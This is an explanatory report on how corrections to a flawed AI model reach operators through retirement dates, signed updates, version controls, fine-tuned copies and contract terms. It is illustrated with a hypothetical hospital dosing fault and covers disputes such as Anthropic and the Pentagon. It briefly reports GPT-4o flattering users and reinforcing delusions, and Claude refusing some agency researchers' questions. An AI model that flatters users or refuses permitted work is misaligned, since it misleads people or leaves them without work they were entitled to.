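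Retirement eventually forces operators off a flawed version, but much too slowly to count as a safety measure. Anthropic retired the September 29, 2025 snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 after fourteen months, and Bedrock customers can use it for more than eighteen. If a developer found the dosing fault in the first month but corrected it only in the next model, a pinned operator could keep running the old version for over a year. By comparison, Anthropic's 2025 server repair reached everyone within two weeks of the first deployment.

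A model's retirement date also has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. Azure sets the date at launch, before anyone knows what faults will turn up. Retirement may not be final for every operator, since OpenAI and AWS both mention private arrangements for continued access.

Retirement also doesn't guarantee that the operator ends up on a good version. With most providers the old model stops working, and the operator has to choose another, possibly in a hurry. In June 2026 Microsoft's schedule listed GPT-4.1 mini as the suggested replacement for GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4.1 mini was due to retire thirteen days after GPT-4o mini. Where Azure upgrades automatically, the service keeps running, but the change can be large. On March 31, 2026 Microsoft moved standard regional deployments from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1,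 which it had not previously offered for that type of deployment. A hospital that had to keep its data in one region could have tested GPT-5.1 before the upgrade only through a different type of deployment, presumably with synthetic patient data.

Microsoft advises operators to treat a new model version like a database upgrade. Every application should have a named person responsible for the model, a record of retirement dates and a tested fallback. For the hospital assistant, a sensible routine would be to pin a version, test each new release on the dosing questions, and switch when the results are at least as good as the pinned version's. This keeps the benefits of pinning without delaying the upgrade until the retirement date, but someone needs to have time to do it.

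### Shorter notice for a safety flaw

Two of the providers reserve the right to retire models sooner. OpenAI's notice periods apply unless "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline." Microsoft can order an "emergency retirement" of a model with compliance or security problems. Microsoft's wording doesn't mention safety, so a model that gives wrong doses to honest users might not qualify. AWS's *Model lifecycle* applies OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception, to one model on Bedrock, GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's retirement rules contain no such exception, but its suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows that it can withdraw a model immediately when a government orders it to.

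The published schedules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS do not label any retirement as a response to a safety flaw. The closest case is GPT-4o. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on OpenAI's decision to end API access to a GPT-4o model in February 2026 and cited one critic, Terre, who considered GPT-4o fundamentally unsafe because it flattered users and reinforced delusions. OpenAI evidently saw no emergency, because it planned to keep two dated snapshots of GPT-4o available until January 2027.

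OpenAI's schedule lists dates and replacements but no reasons. An operator that expected six months' notice and gets three can't tell from the schedule whether OpenAI needs the computing power or has found something wrong with the model. The schedule therefore doesn't help it decide whether to finish its tests first or switch at once.

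## How do fixes reach AI systems that operators run themselves?

Retirement dates work because a host can stop serving a model. But an operator that runs a model on its own machines can keep it as long as the hardware lasts, and a correction takes effect only once a person or an updater program installs it. Suppose the hospital software company moves its assistant onto a server inside each hospital so patient records never leave the building. When the developer retrains the model to correct the children's doses, it has to get several gigabytes of new weights onto machines it can't monitor. Each hospital has to verify that the files come from the developer.

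### One update, from release to rollback

The correction goes through six steps:

1. The developer publishes the new files with a signed description of them.
2. An updater on the hospital's server fetches the description and checks that it is genuine and recent.
3. The updater downloads the files and compares them with the description.
4. It stores the new model beside the old one and tests it.
5. It switches the assistant to the new model.
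6. If the assistant then fails, it restores the old model.

The developer signs the description with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the developer signed it and that nobody has altered it since. However, the signature stays valid after the developer finds a fault in the model. In a *rollback attack*, an attacker who controls the hospital's connection offers last year's model, which gives the wrong doses but still has a genuine signature. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending an old description, so the server never receives notice of the correction.

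The Update Framework, a public specification for updaters, defends against both. Its core ideas come from Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux. The framework divides the authority to sign among four roles, each with its own keys. In the table, a *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents, which changes if anything in the file changes.

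| Role | What its signed file contains | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that count for each role, and how many of them have to sign | Theft of a single key |
| Targets | The size and hash of each file in the update | Altered or substituted files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Combinations of old and new files |
| Timestamp | The size and hash of the current snapshot file, with an early expiry date | Replays of old information |

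On most days the updater needs only the timestamp file, a small file that an automated process re-signs frequently, according to The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*. If the snapshot hash in the file has changed, the updater fetches the other descriptions and then the model. Otherwise, there is nothing new to install. The updater can stop a rollback by rejecting any description older than one it has already seen, and it can detect a freeze from an expired timestamp.

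Frequent signing means keeping the timestamp key on a connected computer, where a thief can reach it more easily. A thief with only that key could not pass off a fake model, because the updater uses the targets keys to verify the files. The developer keeps the root keys offline and can require, say, three out of five to sign any change. If an attacker gets enough root keys, The Update Framework advises assuming that the attacker has already taken over the affected machines.

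An attacker who controls the connection can still block updates. The updater will detect this, but the specification leaves the response to whoever builds the system. The hospital software company has to decide in advance whether an assistant that has not been able to check for updates for a week should carry on, display a warning or stop. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the signing-tools project Sigstore, calls the regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the design and describes the threat it addresses as narrow. Re-signing is useful for safety fixes even without an attacker, because it distinguishes a hospital that has the latest model from one whose connection failed unnoticed in March.

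Developers can also sign the model itself. In a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a single signature covers a list of hashes for the weights, configuration, datasets and tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. This lets an operator detect if someone has paired corrected weights with an outdated tokenizer. NVIDIA signs each version of its models in this format, and IBM publishes instructions for checking that a signature on its Granite models comes from IBM. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models and checking signatures.

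An older, flawed model would pass a signature check just as the corrected one would, because both carry the developer's signature. The Update Framework can deliver any kind of file, including a signed model, and adds information about which version is current. Neither signing nor The Update Framework shows that a model is safe. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that outsiders can't check a model by repeating its training and comparing the results, because two runs of the same procedure produce different weights.

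The Update Framework's part ends when the updater has a verified file. *Edge AI Models*, a guide from Mender, which makes update software for devices, describes the remaining steps for a voice assistant on a small computer. The device has separate folders for the running model, the incoming model and a backup. The updater checks the incoming file while the old model keeps working. It then backs up the old model, stops the service, swaps the files, restarts the service and waits for a report that it is healthy. If anything fails, the updater restores the backup, so the device needs room for two models.

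These checks catch an incomplete download (the updater rejects any language model under 100 MB) and a model that crashes on starting. They would not catch a wrong dose, because a model that recommends too much paracetamol still starts normally. Mender says each product needs its own tests. The hospital software company would have to test the new model on its dosing questions before the switch, ideally by comparing the old and new models' answers, much as Cisco does with its filters.

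### Getting operators to install it

A fix doesn't help a hospital that never runs the updater. Anthropic uses several methods to make people update Claude Code, its coding agent. The model runs on remote servers, but a program on the programmer's computer controls which files and commands the model can use. A flaw in that program can be dangerous even if the model is sound.

Claude Code updates itself in the background by default. Users can instead choose a "stable" channel, which Anthropic says is typically about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions (new faults in things that used to work). A company on that channel gets fewer bad releases but stays exposed to unfixed problems for about a week longer, unless Anthropic speeds up an urgent fix.

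A developer can also block old versions of its client software. In *Claude needs to update and doesn't work when I do*, a 2025 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one user got a message that version 1.0.22 of Claude Code needed an update and that version 1.0.24 or higher was "required to continue." The user had apparently just installed 1.0.34 and still got the message, perhaps because the computer was starting an older copy. The block prevented use of the old version, but it also left the user without a working program.

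Google's coding tool Antigravity has a minimum version too, according to Agentpedia, a third-party help site. The site reports that Google's Linux releases lagged days or weeks behind those for Windows and Mac, so some Linux users lost access before they could get a newer version. It also says that some programmers had gone back to an older version to avoid a new usage quota, and that Google later blocked older versions entirely. If that account is right, a minimum version can enforce commercial terms as well as security fixes.

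Companies that use Claude Code can set their own minimum version through two similarly named settings. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) explains that minimumVersion only stops the updater from installing anything older than a chosen release, so an outdated program still starts. The newer requiredMinimumVersion prevents an outdated program from starting and directs the user to an approved version. According to Anthropic, the update command still works, so blocked users can update. A company can also set a maximum version, which could block a later fix if nobody raises it.

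Requiring a minimum version doesn't stop all use of older releases. Anthropic's *Managed settings* warns that the requirement doesn't end a session that is already running, so a session left open for weeks can miss a rollout. Releases from before June 2026, when Anthropic introduced the setting, presumably ignore it, although a company would most want to block them.

Administrators can also change what Claude Code is allowed to do, without replacing the program, by storing rules on each computer or on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*, Claude Code fetches the server's rules at startup and then every hour. If the connection fails, it normally uses the last copy it received, or starts without those rules if it has never received any. A stricter setting makes the program exit unless it can fetch fresh rules. This prevents people from working under outdated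 restrictions, but it also means a network fault stops them from working.

When a company stores rules in more than one place, Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source and ignores most of the others without warning. A security team could put its restrictions on every laptop and lose most of them when another department sets a single rule in the web console. Administrators can check for this with a status command, or turn on a setting that combines the sources. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* lists Anthropic's settings file beside one for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

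Administrators can use the same rules to stop staff from using a flawed model, but a rule that is too broad can also block the fix. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, an entry that blocks "claude-opus-5" also blocks later versions such as Opus 5.5, which might contain the fix. To block only Opus 5, the administrator has to write "claude-opus-5-0".

A licence with an end date can work without a connection. The developer signs a licence file containing a date, and the program compares it with the computer's clock. After that date the program won't start until the operator installs a new licence, which the developer can supply together with the corrected version. As with retirement, the developer has to choose the date before it knows what faults will turn up. A one-month licence brings corrections sooner than a one-year licence, but the hospital has to renew it twelve times a year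 and loses its assistant if it misses a renewal.

### Devices and isolated networks

Mender's example device is meant for places without a reliable connection, such as a delivery van or a car. Each of its components updates separately, so an urgent change doesn't have to wait for the largest download.

| Component | Typical size | Typical frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Over 1 GB | Every three months |
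| Language model | 318 to 375 MB | Eight times a year |
| Speech recognition | 140 MB | Twice a year |
| Synthetic voice | 60 MB | Every month |
| System prompt | 5 KB | Every week |

The language model in this example is very small. A medicines assistant would probably need a much larger one, which would make the difference in size between the model and a prompt even greater. On a tablet in an ambulance, a new prompt telling the assistant not to answer questions about children's doses could arrive over a weak signal in seconds, while the retrained model might not arrive until the vehicle is back at the station.

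Each device also reports its memory, software and current model to the update server. The operator can then send a prompt only to devices running the model it was written for, and hold back updates from devices that are already faulty. These reports would help the hospital software company find tablets that still give the wrong doses, but for a tablet left in a drawer, the company will see only the last report. Uptane, a standard for such updates to vehicles, has the same four signing roles as The Update Framework and lists blocked updates as a threat.

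Some networks have no direct route to the update server. Mender names hospitals and factories as examples and offers a gateway that passes updates to the devices inside. If the network has no outside connection, a person has to carry the update files in. Isolated government networks presumably work similarly, though their security checks may add delay.

Isolation also complicates the protections described above, because the timestamp file has to cross the boundary along with the model. If the file expires after a day and the courier comes once a month, the updater will treat its information as out of date almost all the time. The administrators could agree on a later expiry date with the developer, but a missing fix could then go unnoticed for longer. They could also run their own signing service inside the network, which would make them, rather than the developer, responsible for keeping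 the timestamp file current.

Controls that depend on the developer's server don't work on isolated systems. The developer can't turn away an outdated program that never contacts it, and a program that must fetch rules from the developer won't start. Administrators can still place rules on each machine themselves. The developer knows which version an isolated agency runs only if the agency tells it, so after releasing a safety fix, it can't count how many users remain exposed.

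### One flaw, many copies

The operator of an open-weight model may be running a modified version of what the developer released. Suppose the developer publishes a base model that contains the dosing fault. The hospital software company *fine-tunes* it (trains it further) on its own medicines data. Another firm compresses the result by storing the weights at lower precision, and a manufacturer builds this smaller version into a bedside tablet. The developer then publishes a corrected base model.

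| Copy | Why the correction doesn't reach it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | It has its own weights, which came from the flawed base | The software company trains and tests it again |
| Compressed model | It came from the flawed fine-tuned model | The second firm compresses the new fine-tuned model |
| Bedside tablet | It holds a copy of the flawed compressed model | The manufacturer issues an update and the hospital installs it |

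Each company has to wait for the one before it, and if one has closed or lost interest, the correction gets no further. The software company can't reuse its old adapter, which fits only the old base model, and training again might lose part of the correction. Williams and colleagues point out that companies that modify a model can weaken the original developer's safety features, sometimes unintentionally.

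Cesarano and Monperrus note that compression can also reduce accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning. Calculating a dose by body weight is such a task, so the compressed version needs retesting even if the corrected base model passes every dosing test. Compressed copies also often keep the original's name, so a hospital may not be able to tell from the name on its tablet whether the model predates the correction.

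A flaw can also spread without anyone copying the weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, and the small model may learn the wrong doses too. Other developers merge several models into one by averaging their weights, and the merged model can inherit flaws from any of them.

Other parts of the assistant may also depend on a particular model. Suppose it searches the medicines database with an embedding model. This model turns each passage into numbers, which form an index that no other embedding model can use. If the company updates the embedding model but forgets to rebuild the index, the assistant will keep answering without showing an error, but it may look up the wrong passages and give worse answers.

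Ordinary software has tools for keeping track of such dependencies. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical AI system from 48 open-source projects and used package managers to trace their dependencies. The projects directly declared 4,664 dependencies, which led to 11,508 packages in total. These packages added nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. Package managers can detect that two code libraries are incompatible, but not that an adapter belongs to another base model or that a prompt expects answers in a different format. The researchers propose a file that would record which model, adapter, index and prompt belong together, so that software could detect a mismatch.

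The original developer also has no complete list of the models that others have made from its own. The Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but according to Cesarano and Monperrus, no software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could automate the search for them. Signed records of each model's origins would help, but companies may have commercial or legal reasons to keep that information secret.

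### What can still change after release

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* came out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. It divides responsibility for reducing risk among the model's original provider, companies that adapt it, services that host it and application developers. It recommends that providers and hosting services plan how they would withdraw a model, but acknowledges that providers effectively cannot shut down systems others have built on published weights. Companies further along the chain therefore have to do much of the risk reduction.

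Operators can update the serving software, which loads the weights and produces answers, without changing the model. This can close a security hole but won't correct the model's dosing errors. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, different serving programs can produce slightly different results from the same weights, so the hospital software company should repeat its dosing tests after such an update too.

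A separate safety classifier is more useful against the dosing fault. It checks text rather than weights, so the operator can use it with a fine-tuned or compressed copy without waiting for anyone to retrain the model. Partnership on AI gives the example of Meta's Llama Guard, an openly available model that application developers can use to filter content. A general filter would probably miss an overdose described in polite language, so someone would have to build a filter for medicines. The operator would also have to install that filter, and anyone who runs the weights can leave it out.

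The provider can quickly correct the model's documentation, for instance by adding a warning against using the model for children's doses. But an operator that downloaded the model a year ago may have no reason to read the documentation again. The companies that made the fine-tuned and compressed versions would also have to copy the warning into their own documentation.

The service that lists the model for download can remove the flawed version or make it harder to find. If it also runs the model for customers, it can stop doing so, which gives it much the same control as a developer that hosts its own model. But it has less control over downloads. Partnership on AI observes that enforcement relies on user accounts, so it works better against people who upload models than against those who download them. Removing the listing prevents new downloads, but existing copies keep running. Removal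 could also do harm if it deletes the page where existing users would have seen the warning, so it is probably better to block the download and keep the page.

Developers have more options before they publish the weights. Partnership on AI suggests first offering a model through an API, watching for problems, and releasing the weights later. If hospitals had reported the wrong doses during that period, the developer could have corrected the model on its own servers before anyone had a copy to fine-tune.

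## What can contracts and usage policies make operators do?

A developer that can't change the software an operator runs can still set conditions on its use. After the dosing fault, the developer might require a pharmacist to check every child's dose, or forbid dosing advice altogether. Either rule would give the developer grounds to act against a hospital software company that ignored it.

### What an operator signs

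Contracts for hosted models often include other documents that the developer can change later. A November 2023 edition of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made the company's usage policies part of the agreement, along with "any other guidelines or policies we may provide in writing." Under that wording, OpenAI could make safety advice binding by issuing it as a policy. Anthropic's terms for customers on Google's cloud similarly include its usage policy and let Anthropic update it (Anthropic, 2024).

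OpenAI has revised its terms since 2023, so a customer who signs today may get different wording. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, dates the last update to May 11, 2026. It also quotes the suspension clause in Anthropic's commercial terms. The table compares these editions.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Uses that comply with the law and OpenAI's policies; operators can't train most kinds of competing model on the answers | Uses that comply with the law, the contract and the usage policy |
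| End users | The operator is responsible for their activity and must not let them break the rules | The usage policy covers them too |
| Reasons for suspension | A legal requirement, a credible risk of harm or liability, or repeated or material breaches of policy | Reasons include a breach of the usage rules, a legal prohibition, a material rise in costs, and a supplier cutting off Anthropic |

Only the hospital software company signs a contract with the developer, so it has to pass on any new restriction by writing it into its own contracts with hospitals or building it into the assistant. Otherwise, a nurse who has never heard of the developer's policy could put the company in breach.

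OpenAI's 2023 terms also barred customers from processing US patients' protected health information unless they first signed a separate healthcare agreement. As a side effect, the developer learns which accounts probably handle medical work, and so whom to warn about a dosing fault.

A contract gives an operator little protection when a government intervenes. Anthropic's suspension clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, lets the company suspend services that the law prohibits, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Under that wording, a hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 would have been unlikely to receive compensation. In the same month, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that the US government would approve early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 one customer at a time.

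### Is there a duty to update?

OpenAI's 2023 terms list seven things a customer must not do, from breaking the law to trading API keys, but running an outdated model version is not among them. The terms require customers to follow reasonable instructions to "replace, modify, or cease use" of a service only when OpenAI believes that someone is likely to claim the service infringes their intellectual property. If a hospital software company were using a model that recommended dangerous doses, OpenAI could not use this clause to make the company stop, and would have to rely on its policies or its power to suspend.

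The same terms make the operator responsible for checking whether answers are accurate enough for its purpose, using human review where appropriate. OpenAI does not warrant that it will correct defects.

When the developer makes the change itself, the operator may have a right to end the contract. In a 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI promises to email customers if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, and must give thirty days' written notice if it does. A classifier that blocked every question about children's doses might count as a material reduction. If so, the hospital software company could leave, but it would have no right under the clause to keep the old behaviour. Five business days is very little time to find and test another model.

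### When a new restriction starts to bind

In many online contracts, continuing to use a service counts as accepting revised terms. Under OpenAI's 2023 terms, a customer could also enter the initial agreement just by using the service. Acceptance through use is convenient for a developer with thousands of customers, but it can bind an operator to a rule that none of the operator's staff have read.

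A notice period gives operators time to prepare. Anthropic announced a revised usage policy in August 2025, a month before it took effect on September 15, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. Anthropic called the policy a "living document" that would change as the risks changed.

If a developer used the same timetable to require a pharmacist's check, the hospital software company would have a month to redesign its screens and tell its customers, and each hospital would have to find a pharmacist with the time. If the company did nothing, it would fall out of compliance on September 15. A month is also far too long to leave a toddler's dose uncorrected, so the developer would need to block the answers in the meantime.

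Large customers can negotiate contracts that fix the permitted uses or the length of notice, and that override the public policy if both sides agree that the contract takes priority. Smaller operators usually have to accept the standard terms, which can conflict with what they have promised their own customers. The hospital software company may have promised hospitals three years of dosing advice, while the developer can forbid that use at a month's notice. Obeying the developer would then mean breaking the promise to the hospitals, unless the company had reserved the right to change its service.

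### What the developer can see and do

OpenAI's 2023 terms let it use customers' content to enforce its policies. It could search that content on its own servers for dosing questions and find operators that still answered them. Under its 2024 terms for Google's cloud, Anthropic received data such as the volume of use but not the content, so it could not have searched for those questions. Anthropic can now see more of how its Mythos-class models are used, because it stores their traffic for 30 days.

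Neither arrangement would reveal whether a pharmacist looked at the dose before a nurse gave it. The developer would learn of a breach only from a complaint, an inspection or an accident. A rule about model versions is much easier to check on the developer's servers, but there the developer can just stop serving the old version. The duty to update would matter most for models on the hospital's servers, where the developer can't see whether the hospital has obeyed it.

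In its 2023 terms, OpenAI agreed to make reasonable efforts to warn a customer and let it resolve the problem before suspending it over a breach. To end the contract for a material breach, OpenAI had to give written notice and allow the customer thirty days to fix the breach, although it could terminate sooner over a credible risk of harm. It could also ask a court to stop abuse of the service.

Operators also had a financial reason to take warnings seriously. If someone sued OpenAI over an operator's product, the operator had to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs. It had to do so even if it had followed every policy, so this requirement did little to reward the operators that reacted fastest.

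### Licences for models that people download

A developer that publishes its weights can attach a *behavioural-use licence*, which lets people copy and modify the model but forbids certain uses. An early example is the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence of August 2022, which came with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Among other things, it forbids using the model to give medical advice, so a language model under the same licence could not lawfully power the hospital assistant. Anyone who distributes a modified version must pass the restrictions on to the next user.

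This licence also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, a duty missing from OpenAI's 2023 list. The developer has almost no way to check whether they comply. The licensor reserves the right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, but it can't do so on a hospital server that never contacts it.

Stricter terms on a later version don't normally bind copies that people already have. The copyright permission in the 2022 licence is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its conditions. If the developer added a ban on children's dosing to its next release, a hospital that stayed on the old release could keep using it under the old terms. The developer could change those terms only if it had reserved the power to do so before the hospital downloaded the model.

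O'Brien and colleagues describe restrictions on open models as largely unenforceable. That fits an anonymous user with a copy on a laptop, but it is probably too pessimistic for a company that sells a medicines assistant under its own name. The developer could find and sue that company, and hospitals might refuse to buy a product that breached its licence.

### Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025

Developers have used their terms against large customers as well as small ones. In August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

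Such terms are common. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers either restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in ways that may discourage outside testing. Anthropic was protecting a commercial interest, but a developer could use the same power against an operator that ignored a safety restriction.

### OpenAI and Cursor, 2026

A year later, OpenAI moved to end a contract because it expected a breach. SpaceX completed its purchase of the code editor Cursor on August 14, 2026, and Cursor's negotiated agreement gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, proposed cutting off Cursor's access on November 12, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI would supply no new models to Cursor in the meantime.

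OpenAI praised Cursor's team but did not trust Cursor's new owner. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had a new level of responsibility for how customers used Astra, its forthcoming model.

The 76 days between announcement and cutoff gave programmers time to adapt. They could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts, although autocomplete and background agents would not work that way, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. The loss would also have been limited, because OpenAI served only 5% of Cursor's customers, according to the company's chief executive in Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.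 A hospital that had tested only one model would have been much worse off.

The refusal to supply new models could itself have kept Cursor's customers from any safety fix that OpenAI made only in its next model.

In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. When the November 12 deadline arrived, it extended access. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that it did not set another deadline. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models will stay in the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build. The agreement also includes stronger protections on how SpaceX and its customers can use the models and their output.

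OpenAI has not described those protections. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the threat of termination got OpenAI better safeguards or mainly a better price.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Like Cursor's customers when they faced losing a model, the Pentagon wanted to keep using Anthropic's Claude, but without some of its restrictions. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later talks, the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

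Anthropic refused to drop these limits in February 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excludes its products from Pentagon contracts, including work done by contractors and subcontractors.

Hegseth made the two designations under separate laws, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful and that it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two laws set different tests. The San Francisco judge read the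 first as requiring a bad motive. The D.C. Circuit majority held that under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, Hegseth only needed to have reasonably found a risk. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under that law too.

The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on Claude, citing evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed a possible operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. This weakens that part of the evidence but does not address the concern about future refusals.

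Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a television interview on November 20 that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions go well beyond the two uses at issue in the talks, and he may have meant the company's general policy. The same article cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. If the report is correct, the Pentagon found it hard to do without a model whose terms it rejected.

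On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

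Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argue that Hegseth announced his decision before supplying the reasons for it. They also warn that no developer can promise to build safe products if it may be excluded for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes.

On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing on the grounds that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The designation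 was still in force in late November.

In the meantime, operators can lose access to a model even if they broke no rule. A defence contractor that built a product on Claude may have to replace the model because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on terms. The Pentagon has already told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products from certain systems, and Steptoe expects it to put pressure on them.

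### Terms that can change under a working system

Developers want to be able to narrow permitted uses because they discover some dangers only after release. Customers that build a hospital ward's routine or a military operation around a model want assurance that it will keep working. Both concerns are about safety, since a model can hurt people by refusing at the wrong moment as well as by giving a wrong dose.

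The Washington ruling extends the customer's concern to updates. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still counted it against Anthropic that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. A developer that can repair a faulty model can also alter a working one, so a defence customer may see a threat in the quick corrections that the developer advertises to a hospital.

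A contract could separate the two powers by fixing the list of forbidden uses for its full term while still letting the developer repair faults at once. The developer would have to tell the customer what had changed. This would suit the hospital software company, which needs wrong doses corrected overnight but can't redesign its product every time a policy changes. It would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what belonged on the list.

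## Do operators act on safety notices?

There seems to be no controlled experiment on whether AI operators act on safety notices. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which security researchers emailed people running vulnerable websites and servers. The emails helped, but in most of the experiments about three-quarters or more of the recipients did not fix the fault.

### What an operator may receive

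Developers and hosts send some notices and leave others for the operator to find.

| Notice | How the operator gets it | What it might contain about the dosing fault |
|---|---|---|
| Email or account alert | The developer or host sends it | A warning not to use the model for children's doses |
| Status page | Someone checks it or subscribes to it | When the wrong answers began and when they stopped |
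| Model or system card | Someone looks it up, usually when choosing a model | Weaknesses the developer found in its tests |
| Usage guide | Someone looks it up while building the product | Advice to have a pharmacist check each dose |
| Security advisory | Someone checks for it or subscribes to it | Which versions of the client library have a flaw, and which version fixes it |

Cards are a poor way to deliver urgent news, because operators have little reason to reopen them after launch. Email is faster, but operators may overlook it among their other messages.

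### Advisories that software can read

Security teams receive far more advisories than they can read, so some suppliers also publish them in a machine-readable format, such as the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) from the standards body OASIS. A CSAF file identifies the publisher and date, lists the products concerned with their exact versions, and describes each flaw. It can also record each flaw's severity, affected and fixed versions, and remedy.

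A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement can form part of a CSAF file. It gives one product's status for one known flaw: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" status saves operators work when a product contains a flawed library but never runs the flawed part.

An operator could use these files as follows:

1. It keeps an inventory of its software, including version numbers.
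2. A program regularly downloads new advisories from each supplier.
3. The program compares the products and versions in them with the inventory.
4. It opens a task for each match and sets the rest aside.

If the developer published a file listing the flawed snapshot, such a program could find the hospital assistant even if the engineer who was emailed was on holiday. An operator that used an alias would also need to record which snapshot the alias referred to.

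There is no well-known case of an AI developer issuing a file like this about a model's behaviour, and the format does not easily fit such faults. Security advisories describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but the dosing fault harms people who ask honest questions. The fault may also lie in a classifier or system prompt that has no public version number to list.

### Four experiments with emails

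In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read private data from a server's memory. Three weeks later, many servers were still vulnerable. Zakir Durumeric, Frank Li and others found contact addresses for them in public registers and split the 4,648 contacts at random into two groups. They emailed the first group a list of its vulnerable servers and a link to a repair guide, and did the same for the second group nine days later. *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* (Li, 2019) reports that 20.6% of the first group had begun patching within a day, compared with 10.8% of the second group, which had not yet been emailed.

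Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks, so few recipients can have learned about it from the email. All 17 who answered a survey already knew about it and had taken some action. They said that they did not control the servers that were still vulnerable, or that their own scans must have missed them. The list of machines was therefore probably the most useful part of the email. A developer could likewise list the accounts and snapshots affected by the dosing fault, since a general announcement leaves each operator to work out whether it has the problem.

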